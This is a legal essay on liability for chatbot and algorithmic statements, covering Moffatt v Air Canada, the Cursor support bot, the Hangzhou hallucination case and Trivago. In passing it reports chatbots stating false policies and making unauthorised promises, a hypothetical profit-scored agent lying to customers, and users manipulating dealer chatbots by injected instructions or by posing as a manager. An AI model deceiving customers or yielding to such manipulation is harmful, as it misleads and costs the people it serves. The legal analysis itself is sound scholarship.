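The High Court agreed with the regulator that this was unconscionable conduct, which section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law forbids. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* emphasises that the college was liable without evidence that its decision makers wanted students to suffer. The court also held Blake Wills, the college's former acting chief executive, liable as an accessory because he knew the essential facts. Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* interprets the decision to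 mean that an accessory does not need to know that the conduct was unconscionable, and that courts can infer a company's intentions from its systems.

Suppose a company lets its AI agent negotiate prices and decide refunds, scores it only on profit, and then stops the human review that used to catch false statements. No manager knows about any particular lie. A court following Bant could still conclude from the whole arrangement, including the decision to drop the review, that the company meant to profit in whatever way the agent found. A manager who knew how the arrangement worked and what it was doing to customers might also be personally liable under the reasoning about Wills.

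The theory's legal authority is less certain. Two of the seven judges in *Productivity Partners*, Gordon and Edelman, reasoned consistently with Bant's model and cited it, according to her own note on the case. In *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, an email to fellow academics, Bant (2024) suggested that the two judgments arguably set out general theories of corporate intention for both civil and criminal law. That may be correct, but the claim was for unconscionable conduct under a statute, and it did not require proof that the college had made a statement it knew to be false.

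A learned model also makes it hard to say what the "system" is. Captain Cook College could describe its enrolment process before and after the change, and the purpose of the missing telephone call was obvious. A deployer chooses the instructions, the score and the amount of human review, but it does not choose the model's learned tendencies and may not be able to discover them in advance. If the system includes only what the company chose, a deployer that told its agent to be truthful has adopted an honest system, even if the agent lies. If it also includes the learned tendencies, the company intends whatever its model regularly does, including mistakes that cost the company money. Bant's defenders could reply that a tendency becomes part of the system once the company knows about it and carries on. This is plausible, but it again raises the question of how specific a warning has to be.

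A company can clearly intend to profit without knowing that a statement is false. A court could infer from the vending instructions that the company wanted the lowest possible price for soda. To find deceit, it would also have to infer that the company did not believe what the agent wrote about its current supplier, and the instructions do not mention that supplier. A judge who drew this inference simply because the email was false and profitable would be applying an effect-based standard but calling it fraud. The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would openly adopt objective standards for AI. The Australian regulator did not have to prove fraud against the college, because section 21 does not require it.

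## Air Canada and negligent misrepresentation by a chatbot

A customer who sues for negligent misrepresentation does not have to prove that anyone at the company knew the statement was false. Jake Moffatt won such a claim against Air Canada in February 2024 at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to the Canadian law firm Lerners. Rivers (2024) decided the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline.

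### What the passenger read and did

Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that passengers who had "already travelled" could claim the discount within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page called "Bereavement travel", where the airline stated that it did not accept requests once the travel was complete. Moffatt also telephoned Air Canada that day to ask how big the discount might be, and learned that each flight would cost about $380 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). There was no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming the discount after travelling.

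Moffatt bought a flight to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a flight home for $845.38. Moffatt first applied for a refund on 17 November, the day before the flight home. The return ticket might have qualified even under the real policy, as Rivers quoted it from the webpage, because Moffatt had not yet taken that flight. Rivers did not address this point, and Information Age reports that passengers had to apply before booking, which would rule the ticket out.

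In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline the screenshot. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link. The employee also said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline did not pay Moffatt.

### The claim and the airline's defences

Moffatt had not named a legal claim. Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation and took its five elements from *Queen v Cognos* (1993), a Supreme Court of Canada case about false statements in a job interview.

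| Element | How Rivers dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Duty of care | Air Canada owed one because it was selling a service to a consumer |
| False or misleading statement | The airline's own webpage contradicted the chatbot |
| Lack of reasonable care | Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" |
| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong |
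| Loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare |

The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers' own, though press reports often attribute it to Air Canada. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He answered that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

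The argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies routinely answer for what their staff tell customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a discussion on a mailing list for private-law scholars, Hoyle (2024) observed that the airline had given the chatbot apparent authority to answer customers' questions, as it would a human agent in a live chat. A company gives someone apparent authority when it leads outsiders to believe that person may speak for it, and it then has to accept what the person tells them. In the same discussion, Barry Allan of the University of Otago wondered whether the airline had borrowed its argument from defamation law, where some courts had held Google not responsible for search results that no human had reviewed. A Munich court has since taken a different view of generated text, holding Google liable for its AI Overviews.

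Air Canada also argued that the correct information was on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. This reasoning is persuasive when the page is hard to find, and a little less so here, because the chatbot's answer linked to the page and Moffatt was about to spend more than $1,600. But readers would expect a link in the middle of a confident answer to give more detail, and few would expect it to lead to the opposite rule.

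Air Canada's last defence was its tariff, the published conditions on which it carries passengers, but it described the terms without filing them. Rivers held that a "sophisticated litigant" should know better, and that the airline had not proved any contractual defence. The case therefore leaves open whether a suitable term would have protected the airline. Kelvin Low, another participant in the mailing-list discussion, asked whether the term Air Canada relied on was an entire agreement clause, which limits the deal to the written contract, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer.

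### The damages

Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in without the misrepresentation. Air Canada gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so he accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight, added taxes and charges, and awarded $650.88, the difference between that total and the price paid. His line items add up to a difference of $670.88, but he made two $10 arithmetic errors, both of which lowered the award. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. He refused to deduct a $200 coupon that the airline had offered, because nothing showed that Moffatt had accepted it.

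The award gave Moffatt the discount as if the chatbot's answer had been true, but damages for negligence normally compare what happened with what would have happened if the customer had received the correct answer. The result is still defensible, because Air Canada did offer a bereavement fare to people who asked before flying, and a correct answer would probably have led Moffatt to do so. If a chatbot promised a discount that had never existed, the customer would find it harder to recover the discount, because the correct answer would have been that there was none. The customer could claim only what the false answer caused him to spend or give up.

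### How much weight the ruling can bear

*Moffatt* is at most persuasive authority, since the tribunal's decisions do not bind any court, or even its other members. The tribunal also heard little legal argument. Daly (2024), in the same mailing-list discussion as Hoyle, pointed out that this tribunal generally does not let lawyers represent the parties, which may explain why a large airline offered such a weak defence. Steve Hedley, who started the discussion, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "rather superficially".

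The chatbot was probably not a language model. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* quotes an airline spokesperson saying it was "developed before generative AI capabilities … became available". Rivers heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* suggests that it may have matched keywords to prepared replies, in which case the fault may have been an inaccurate or outdated script. If so, someone would have written or approved the sentence about 90 days, and the case would be about an ordinary error on a website.

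Courts had dealt with automated statements long before *Moffatt*. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman cites *State Farm v Bockhorst* (1972), in which an American appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed. The judges reasoned that a computer does only what its programmers direct, so "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." That reasoning suits a scripted chatbot well but is weaker for a language model, whose programmers did not direct it to give any particular answer about fares. Sookman first treated *Moffatt* as a step forward for the law, but after reading the spokesperson's statement he concluded that it merely confirms the old rule and offers no guidance on AI.

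That seems slightly too dismissive. Rivers' answer to the "separate entity" argument depended on where the statement appeared, not how the software produced it. Low thought Rivers must be right that a company may use any technology it likes, "deterministic or stochastic", to make statements, but should expect to be liable if they are false. A language model's output is usually stochastic, meaning partly random. The ruling is therefore a reasonable guide to whose statement a chatbot's answer is, but a poor guide to whether the company was careless.

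A search for later rulings has turned up little. Jasper Wong, in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, describes *Moffatt* as seemingly the only authority directly on point and notes that Rivers cited no other case when finding a duty of care. The closest contrasting ruling is from China, where a Hangzhou court rejected a user's claim over a chatbot that had promised him compensation.

### Negligence or strict liability

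Rivers applied the law of negligence and found in one sentence that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but he did not identify anything the airline should have done differently. His next sentences concern the other webpage, which bears on whether Moffatt should have trusted the chatbot. Sookman considers this lack of explanation unfortunate. He suggests that Air Canada might have described how it trained and tested the chatbot and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent.

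Rivers evidently did not think he was imposing strict liability, meaning liability without fault, because he treated carelessness as a separate requirement. He used the words "all the information on its website" to decide whose statement it was. On their own, those words could be read to mean that a company must pay whenever some of that information is false and a customer reasonably relies on it.

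A better explanation is that Rivers inferred carelessness from the facts. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Fontaine v British Columbia* (1998) that circumstantial evidence can establish negligence if the defendant does not answer it. Air Canada had published one policy on a web page and the opposite policy through its chatbot, which anyone who compared the two would have noticed. It did not explain how this had happened. Rivers explicitly drew an adverse inference from the airline's silence about the price of a bereavement fare, and he could have done the same about its precautions, although he did not say so.

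Inferring carelessness from a false answer is sound for a scripted chatbot, because the wrong sentence stays in a file until someone corrects it. The inference is much weaker for a language model, which might give the right answer to 9,999 people and the wrong one to the next. A reviewer who had read the first 9,999 answers would have found nothing to fix. But a claimant like Moffatt cannot see how the chatbot works or how it was reviewed. If a tribunal infers carelessness from a false answer and leaves the company to disprove it, the result is close to section 2(1) of the English Misrepresentation Act, which expressly puts the burden of proof on the business. A company that keeps no records of its testing would then face something like strict liability, while one with good records might avoid liability.

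### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, gives the fullest account of what a claimant has to show. It comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led body that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology. The UKJT consulted on a draft in January and February 2026 and published the final text on 7 July, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements, on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

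The taskforce largely agrees with Rivers about whose statement a chatbot's answer is. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, a business may be liable if it holds out a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, or represents that the chatbot's answers are true. A court would probably treat the answers of a chatbot on a business's own website as made by or for that business. Someone who merely passes on text as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that no English court has yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a legal person.

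The taskforce departs from *Moffatt* on carelessness. It would look for fault in decisions about design, testing and deployment, not in the output itself, because it takes the view that an AI system is not a legal person. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a member of the statement's expert group, explains that nobody can therefore be vicariously liable for an AI system in the way an employer is for an employee's wrongs.

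If an airline clerk carelessly tells a passenger to claim the discount after the flight, the airline is liable for the clerk's carelessness, however well it chose and trained her. If a carefully tested chatbot gives the same answer, no employee has been careless, and on the taskforce's approach the passenger may recover nothing in negligence. An airline could thus reduce its liability by replacing staff with software that makes the same mistakes.

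Wong's approach might avoid this. He argues that the principles for human advisers should apply equally to machines, and that a company which markets a chatbot as an "intelligent assistant" may have taken on a duty to provide a service comparable to a human secretary's. His argument concerns the scope of the duty, but a court could extend it to the standard of care and ask whether a competent clerk would have given the chatbot's answer. An airline clerk should know the bereavement policy, so the answer Moffatt received would fall below that standard however much the airline had tested the chatbot. For simple questions about a company's own terms, this would come very close to strict liability. The taskforce's version keeps more of the traditional requirement of fault, but it gives customers less protection than they had when dealing with human staff.

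The final statement did add a form of liability that does not depend on careless use of AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that someone with a "non-delegable" duty, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, is likely to be liable if AI causes the harm the duty was meant to prevent, even if using the AI was not negligent. Courts recognise few such duties, and an airline's duty to describe its fares correctly is not obviously one of them.

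An English court could also, in theory, reduce the damages of a passenger who ignored a link, on the ground that his own carelessness was contributory negligence. Rivers could only decide whether the passenger's reliance was reasonable. An English court would probably be reluctant to make such a reduction. In *Gran Gelato v Richcliff* (1992), a judge refused to reduce damages for a tenant who had not made its own enquiries, because the landlord had meant the tenant to rely on the answers it received. Enyo Law also reports the taskforce's view that a non-commercial user is less likely than a business to lose damages in this way.

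For deceit, the taskforce would require that a person knew enough about the "parameters" of the false statement and intended others to act on it, or was reckless about its truth. This test resembles *Quoine*'s focus on the programmer's knowledge and would not have helped Moffatt.

### Reasonable care when some answers will be wrong

Knowing that its language model will sometimes be wrong does not by itself make a company negligent or fraudulent, but the company must still take reasonable precautions. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for carelessness as a formula. A defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution when *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. English and Canadian courts weigh much the same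 factors without the formula.

Suppose an airline's chatbot answers a million questions a year, and one answer in a thousand costs a customer $300. The expected loss is $300,000 a year. A check that costs $50,000 and catches most of these errors is worth having, so an airline that does without it is careless. If catching the last hundred errors would cost $5 million, the airline may reasonably leave them uncorrected, and the hundred affected customers lose $30,000 in total. Negligence law allows this outcome. The same outcome is the main argument for strict liability, because the airline could compensate all hundred customers for far less than it would cost to prevent the errors.

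Lawyers mention testing before release more often than any other precaution, and both McMillan and the Competition and Markets Authority recommend it. But testing can miss rare errors. If a company asks a chatbot 3,000 realistic questions and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below one in a thousand (the general rule is 3 divided by the number of tests). At a million questions a year, that still allows up to 1,000 false answers. Clean results are therefore good evidence that the company took care, but weak evidence that nobody will be misled, particularly when customers ask questions that the testers did not think of.

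The company can also limit what the chatbot can say, for example by letting it quote passages about refunds only from an approved text and having it pass everything else to a human. McMillan suggests that companies consider a simple rule-based chatbot for the same reason. Such limits largely prevent invented policies but not outdated ones, so someone also has to update the approved text whenever the policy changes. If Air Canada's chatbot did work from a script, the approved text was the source of the problem.

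Monitoring matters more in negligent misrepresentation than in deceit, because failing to monitor can itself be negligent. A deployer could check a sample of conversations against its current policies each week, and look more closely at answers that involve money. Enyo Law advises businesses to think early about preserving evidence such as audit logs and testing documents. Those records would help a careful company prove that it took care, but they would help a claimant if they showed that the company had seen the same error before.

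A company has a poor excuse for repeating an error it already knows about. Air Canada told Moffatt in February 2023 that it had noted the problem. A passenger who received the same answer a month later would have had a much stronger case than Moffatt did. A company correcting such an error should arguably also contact customers who have already received the false answer, since fixing the chatbot does not help them. Italy's competition authority has examined in detail the separate issue of warnings that a chatbot may be wrong.

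Much of this may be outside the deployer's control if it bought the chatbot from someone else. Kirsten Thompson of the law firm Dentons, quoted by National Magazine, compares the likely dispute between buyer and seller to one over a bad temporary worker, in which the employer blames the agency and the agency blames the employer's training. The taskforce thinks that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is more exposed to negligence claims than the developer of a general-purpose model, who cannot foresee every use. A company that sells chatbots specifically to airlines, for example, should expect passengers to ask about refunds.

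### Cursor's invented policy

An incident in April 2025 shows how these precautions might work with a real language model. Customers of Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool, were suddenly logged out when they switched between devices, and some wrote to customer support. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a reply from "Sam" called this "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature". There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI system. After customers complained online and some reported cancelling their subscriptions, co-founder Michael Truell wrote that this was "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot".

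Truell, quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, said the logouts appeared to come from a bug that affected people with slow connections. Testing before release would probably not have prevented the false answer, because the bug was new and nobody would have thought to ask about it. A rule that the system could describe policies only by quoting approved text might well have worked, since there was no text to quote and the question would have gone to a human. Monitoring might also have worked if staff had noticed several customers asking about the same sudden problem.

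A Cursor customer would have a good case on most of the elements that Rivers applied. The email presented a nonexistent policy as already in force, it came from the company's own customer support, and the human name made it reasonable to trust. Cursor has since begun to label AI replies in email support. That looks like a simple precaution it could have taken earlier, although American courts generally do not accept a later improvement as proof of earlier negligence.

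Claimants may find it difficult to prove loss. Someone who bought a second subscription in order to use a second computer could claim its price. A customer who cancelled in anger lost the tool but also stopped paying for it, and may have no loss that a court would measure. Cursor refunded the developer who first raised the issue, so he had little left to sue for. Wong doubts that an individual would find it worthwhile to sue a company such as OpenAI over one negligent answer. McMillan advises companies to consider settling these disputes, noting that an award of $812.02 made international news. If companies take that advice, courts will have few chances to decide how much care a deployer owes.

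## The Hangzhou ruling on a chatbot that promised compensation

In 2025, a Chinese user sued the company that had built a general-purpose chatbot on its own language model, over a false answer about a university with which the company had no connection. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's false answer, but this user received no compensation. The Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes in eastern China, held that the company had taken enough care and that the chatbot's offer of compensation did not bind the company. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, no Chinese court had previously ruled on a developer's liability for a hallucination.

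### The conversation and the lawsuit

The fullest account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Zhejiang Legal Daily (浙江法治报). The user, surnamed Liang, registered in March 2025 and accepted the user agreement. On 29 June he asked about applying to a university, and the chatbot gave him false information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that the campus existed. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* quotes its offer as "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan". After Liang showed it the admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

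Liang sued for only 9,999 yuan (about $1,400), a tenth of the promised sum. Chinese courts charge a flat fee of 50 yuan for claims of up to 10,000 yuan, which may explain why he claimed that amount. He argued that the chatbot had misled him and promised to pay.

The court must have dismissed the case by 29 December 2025, when it announced that the judgment had taken effect. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, cites that announcement. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the dismissal to January 2026, when the press reported the case. Neither side appealed. The court had not released the full judgment by February 2026, so its reasoning is known mainly from its own summary.

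### Whether the promise bound the company

In Chinese law, a promise is binding only if it is a declaration of intent, meaning an outward expression of an intent to create legal rights or duties. The court held that the chatbot was not a legal person, so it could not make such a declaration or act as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the model to express any intention to pay, and had never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output. The court also thought that neither common understanding nor business custom gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.

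The chatbot's lack of legal personality is a weak argument on its own. A ticket machine is not a legal person either, but its owner has to honour the tickets it sells because the owner chose to sell tickets through it. The court's better argument is that this company had not chosen to offer compensation through its chatbot.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, wrote the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* as a template for national legislation. Unless the parties to a contract have agreed otherwise, article 7 attributes an automated system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL adds that an unexpected outcome is not enough to deny attribution. The article seems to cover an airline that uses a chatbot to explain its refund terms. The Hangzhou company offered its chatbot for finding information and writing text, so it is doubtful that the company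 was using it "for that purpose" when it offered Liang money.

Apparent authority would probably lead to the same result. A seller that puts a chatbot in its customer-service channel gives the impression that the chatbot may speak for it. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for its website chatbot's misrepresentations and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot does much less to suggest that the chatbot may settle claims for it.

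A company can bind itself to pay if its product fails. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co* (1892), a manufacturer advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its remedy, and the English Court of Appeal made it pay. But the manufacturer had published that offer itself and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show it was sincere. Mrs Carlill had used the remedy as the advertisement asked. Liang gave nothing in return for the chatbot's promise, and in common-law countries that would usually defeat a contract claim even if a director had made the promise.

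### The one-dollar Chevrolet

Some offers are too good for a reasonable buyer to believe, whether a person or a chatbot makes them. In December 2023 Chris Bakke tried out a chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California. According to the AI Incident Database, he first told it to agree with anything the customer said and to end every answer by calling it "a legally binding offer". He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot into ‘selling’ him a Chevy* reports that the car was worth over $76,000 and that the dealer refused to honour the deal and shut the chatbot down.

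Bakke would almost certainly have lost in court, because he knew that the offer was a mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), an English judge refused to enforce an offer of hare skins priced by the pound instead of by the piece, because a buyer in that trade must have noticed the error. Bakke's case was even weaker than that buyer's, because he had dictated the words of the offer himself.

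A smaller discount is harder to judge. The Decoder reports that Colin Fraser got a chatbot to cut the price of a used Chevrolet from $18,633 to $17,300 by posing as a manager at the dealership. His deception would defeat any claim he made, but an honest buyer offered the same 7% discount would have no reason to suspect a mistake. A dealer that let its chatbot discuss prices would then have a weak case for refusing to sell at that price.

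Unlike Bakke, Liang did not trick the chatbot, so he deserves more sympathy. But an offer of 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer about a campus is hard to take seriously, and Liang already believed the answer was wrong when the chatbot made the offer.

### Sellers' own chatbots in China

Chinese consumer bodies and court staff say that businesses can still be responsible for what their chatbots tell customers, despite the Hangzhou ruling. 齐 (2026), in *AI客服承诺不实怎么办*, a People's Daily report, describes a buyer who paid a 2,000 yuan deposit on a used car. The seller's AI assistant had told him that the price of 28,700 yuan included the transfer fee, but a salesperson then asked for another 1,000 yuan for it. An official of the China Consumers Association said that when a business deploys an AI system, the system's answers are part of the business's service, whereas a third party's general-purpose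 AI usually cannot make promises for the business. 北京日报's *人工智能客服的“官方承诺”算数吗？* (2026) reports that the association later warned businesses not to excuse themselves by saying that an algorithm had generated the answer, or to use disclaimers to reduce their liability unreasonably.

Li Peiran, a judge's assistant at a Beijing court, explains how contract law applies in 北京日报's *电商智能客服的承诺算不算数？* (2026). A specific promise from a shop's own chatbot, such as a full refund for goods damaged in transit, can become a term of the contract. A vague assurance that the shop will try to help cannot. A customer who knew or should have known that an answer was an obvious error also cannot hold the shop fully to it. These are opinions, not rulings, but under this approach a passenger with Moffatt's screenshot would have a good claim in China too.

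### Why the court required fault

Liang could still win in tort, the law of civil wrongs, if the false information had wrongfully caused him loss. His claim would have been easier if the chatbot were a product, because Chinese product liability does not require fault. The court decided that the chatbot was a service, as it is classed under the national Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, and applied the ordinary rule in article 1165 of the Civil Code, which does require fault.

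Apart from the label, the court reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no specific use and no workable standard for inspecting its quality, that its content is not usually highly dangerous, and that the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control its answers. The court also feared that strict liability would hold back the industry. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes a contrasting Chinese ruling, in which a driver had bought an electric car because of the seller's claims about its automatic emergency braking. The manual warned that the system only assisted the driver, but the court in that case held that the system still fell short of consumers' reasonable expectations of safety.

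Engineers can test emergency braking more completely than anyone can test a general-purpose chatbot, because braking has only one function. The distinction is less convincing for a chatbot that only answers questions about a bank's fees, because the bank can check the answers against its price list. The EU, by contrast, will treat software as a product under its new liability rules.

The argument about control also applies better to the chatbot's error about the campus than to its promise of compensation. No company can check every fact about every university, but it can foresee that its chatbot will sometimes offer money on its behalf, and it can instruct the model not to make such offers or filter them out. The court does not appear to have asked whether this company had tried to prevent them.

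Xiao Wan, who heads the court's cross-border trade division, defended the fault standard in 浙江法治报. He argued that strict liability at an early stage could discourage innovation, while a fault standard can develop along with the technology. That flexibility should also benefit users, because as models improve, a precaution that was adequate in 2025 may be considered careless a few years later.

### The provider's three duties

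The court divided the provider's duty of care by subject.

| Subject | What the provider must do | The court's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or harmful content | Review it strictly | False information about a campus is not illegal content |
| Warnings | Tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and warn them at the time when major interests are at stake | The company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface |
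| Accuracy | Use the technical measures that are usual in the industry | The company used retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents for the model to draw on, and other safeguards |

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, calls the duty not to generate illegal content a duty of result, because the provider is at fault whenever its system generates such content. The duty on accuracy is a duty of means, so the provider only has to make a reasonable effort. CTILS traces this to article 4(5) of the Interim Measures, which requires providers to improve accuracy but not to guarantee it. The court would expect more from services in healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

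The court was generous to the company in its finding on warnings. A general notice that answers may be wrong does little to counter a chatbot that repeats a specific falsehood when challenged and offers compensation if it is wrong. The court evidently did not think a question about university admissions needed a warning at the time, although an application can matter more to a student than most purchases.

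Another weakness of the accuracy test is that a provider can meet it even if the whole industry is careless. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the formula in *Carroll Towing*, had rejected industry practice as the measure of care in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tugs carried none. On that reasoning, a cheap filter against promises of money could be part of reasonable care even if no competitor used one.

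Providers do sometimes lose under a fault standard. Hogan Lovells report that the same Hangzhou court held an AI platform liable for contributory copyright infringement because it had not taken reasonable steps to stop users generating images of the Japanese character Ultraman. Jiang (2026) reports in *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court later ordered two AI providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan because they had used AI to mass-produce fake product endorsements. Neither ruling was based on an isolated wrong answer that the company had tried to prevent.

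The type of harm also mattered. Because Liang claimed only financial loss, the court would not infer a wrong from the harm itself, as it might have if the chatbot had damaged his reputation or property. This may partly explain why the outcome differed from the Munich ruling against Google, whose AI summaries had maligned the businesses that sued.

### How far the ruling conflicts with *Moffatt*

Liang said he had missed the chance to apply and had spent money on checking the information and pursuing his rights. He offered no evidence of any loss, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected his decision about applying. He would have lost in Canada too, because negligent misrepresentation also requires reliance and loss. Moffatt had receipts for two full-price tickets as evidence of his loss.

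The statements also differed. Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's own terms, which the airline could have checked more easily than anyone, whereas the Hangzhou chatbot misdescribed a university that the company did not run. Liang could check the university's website, as he eventually did. The chatbot's notices worked rather like the bankers' words "without responsibility" in *Hedley Byrne*, since they told users not to assume that the company vouched for the answers. The promise of compensation is closer to *Moffatt*, because it concerned what the company itself would do. But it described no existing policy, and Liang did not spend money in reliance on it before he discovered the error.

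The two decisions differ most on proof of carelessness. Air Canada gave no evidence of its precautions, and Rivers took only one sentence to find that it had been careless. The Hangzhou company submitted evidence of its safeguards and regulatory filings, which the court examined.

A case from Jiangsu province falls between the two. *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导* (张, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an AI app told a user it had reserved a restaurant table for him, with a time and a number of guests. The restaurant did not accept bookings through the app, and the developer knew the app could not make them. The app was not the restaurant's own, but its false statement was about its own actions. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told the newspaper that a platform cannot plead "hallucination" if it fails in its duty of care or encourages unreasonable reliance.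 When the reporter later tried to book a table, the app replied that it could not do so directly, which suggests that the developer could have prevented the false confirmation.

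## Trivago and liability for a misleading ranking algorithm

The Hangzhou company avoided liability partly because it had taken reasonable care, but neither care nor good faith is a defence under section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law. Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia applied that rule to an algorithm's output in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020). The Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, had sued Trivago, which ran a hotel price comparison website, over the offer it displayed most prominently. Trivago lost the trial in January 2020 and an appeal that November. In April 2022 the judge ordered it to pay A$44.7 million.

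### How Trivago chose the top offer

Trivago collected prices for the same hotel from booking sites such as Expedia and charged consumers nothing. A booking site paid Trivago a fee whenever a consumer clicked on its offer, even if the consumer never booked, and each site bid how much it would pay per click. For each hotel, Trivago displayed one offer in large green type with white space around it. Three others appeared beside it in smaller type, and consumers could see the rest by clicking "More Deals".

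An algorithm chose the green offer. It excluded any offer whose bid per click was below a minimum that Trivago had set, however cheap the room. It scored each offer, mainly on the room price and the bid, and the highest score won the green position. It ignored breakfast, free cancellation and everything else about the room except its price. A site offering a room for A$200 could therefore lose the green position to one that charged A$210 and bid more.

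### What consumers understood

The ACCC argued that the green offer's colour, size and position implied that it was the cheapest, or at least better than the others in some other way. No text on the page stated that it was the cheapest, but the judge agreed with the ACCC. Trivago had promised "the ideal hotel for the best price" in its television advertisements, and he took "best" to mean cheapest because the advertisements mentioned different prices for "the exact same room".

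He asked how an ordinary, reasonable person booking accommodation online would understand the page. Robert Slonim, an economist at the University of Sydney, gave evidence that most people who face too many options accept the first satisfactory one. Trivago's figures were consistent with this. Over about 13 months, consumers clicked a green offer in 20.0 million sessions on the site, but the full list of deals appeared in only 4.7 million.

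Trivago relied on explanations that appeared when a consumer held the cursor over certain parts of the page. One mentioned "the compensation paid by the booking site". The judge found this wording opaque because it did not make clear that Trivago received the money or how much the payment affected the ranking. In *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed on appeal. They added that users know no human intervenes between a search and its results, and therefore expect an objective ranking, not somebody's opinion.

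Automation thus strengthened the false impression. With a chatbot, the same reasoning could help either the customer or the company. Customers may expect a company's software to state its refund policy accurately, but many have also heard that chatbots make things up.

### How the ACCC proved its case

Trivago supplied data on hotel offers in four capital cities on three dates between December 2017 and April 2018. Victor Bajanov, of the data firm Quantium, analysed the data for the ACCC, and David Parkes, a Harvard professor, analysed it for Trivago. They wrote separate reports, then a joint one, and gave evidence together. They agreed that in 66.8% of listings, the top offer was more expensive than another available offer.

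| Top offer compared with the cheapest offer | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Same price | 33.2% |
| Up to 1% dearer | 29.9% |
| 1% to 5% dearer | 16.2% |
| 5% to 10% dearer | 9.4% |
| More than 10% dearer | 11.3% |

In nearly half of the 66.8%, the top offer for a A$200 room would have been at most A$2 more than the cheapest. The comparison also included offers that Trivago had excluded from its website. Neither point helped Trivago on liability, because the top offer was often not the cheapest, and the cheapest was sometimes not on the site.

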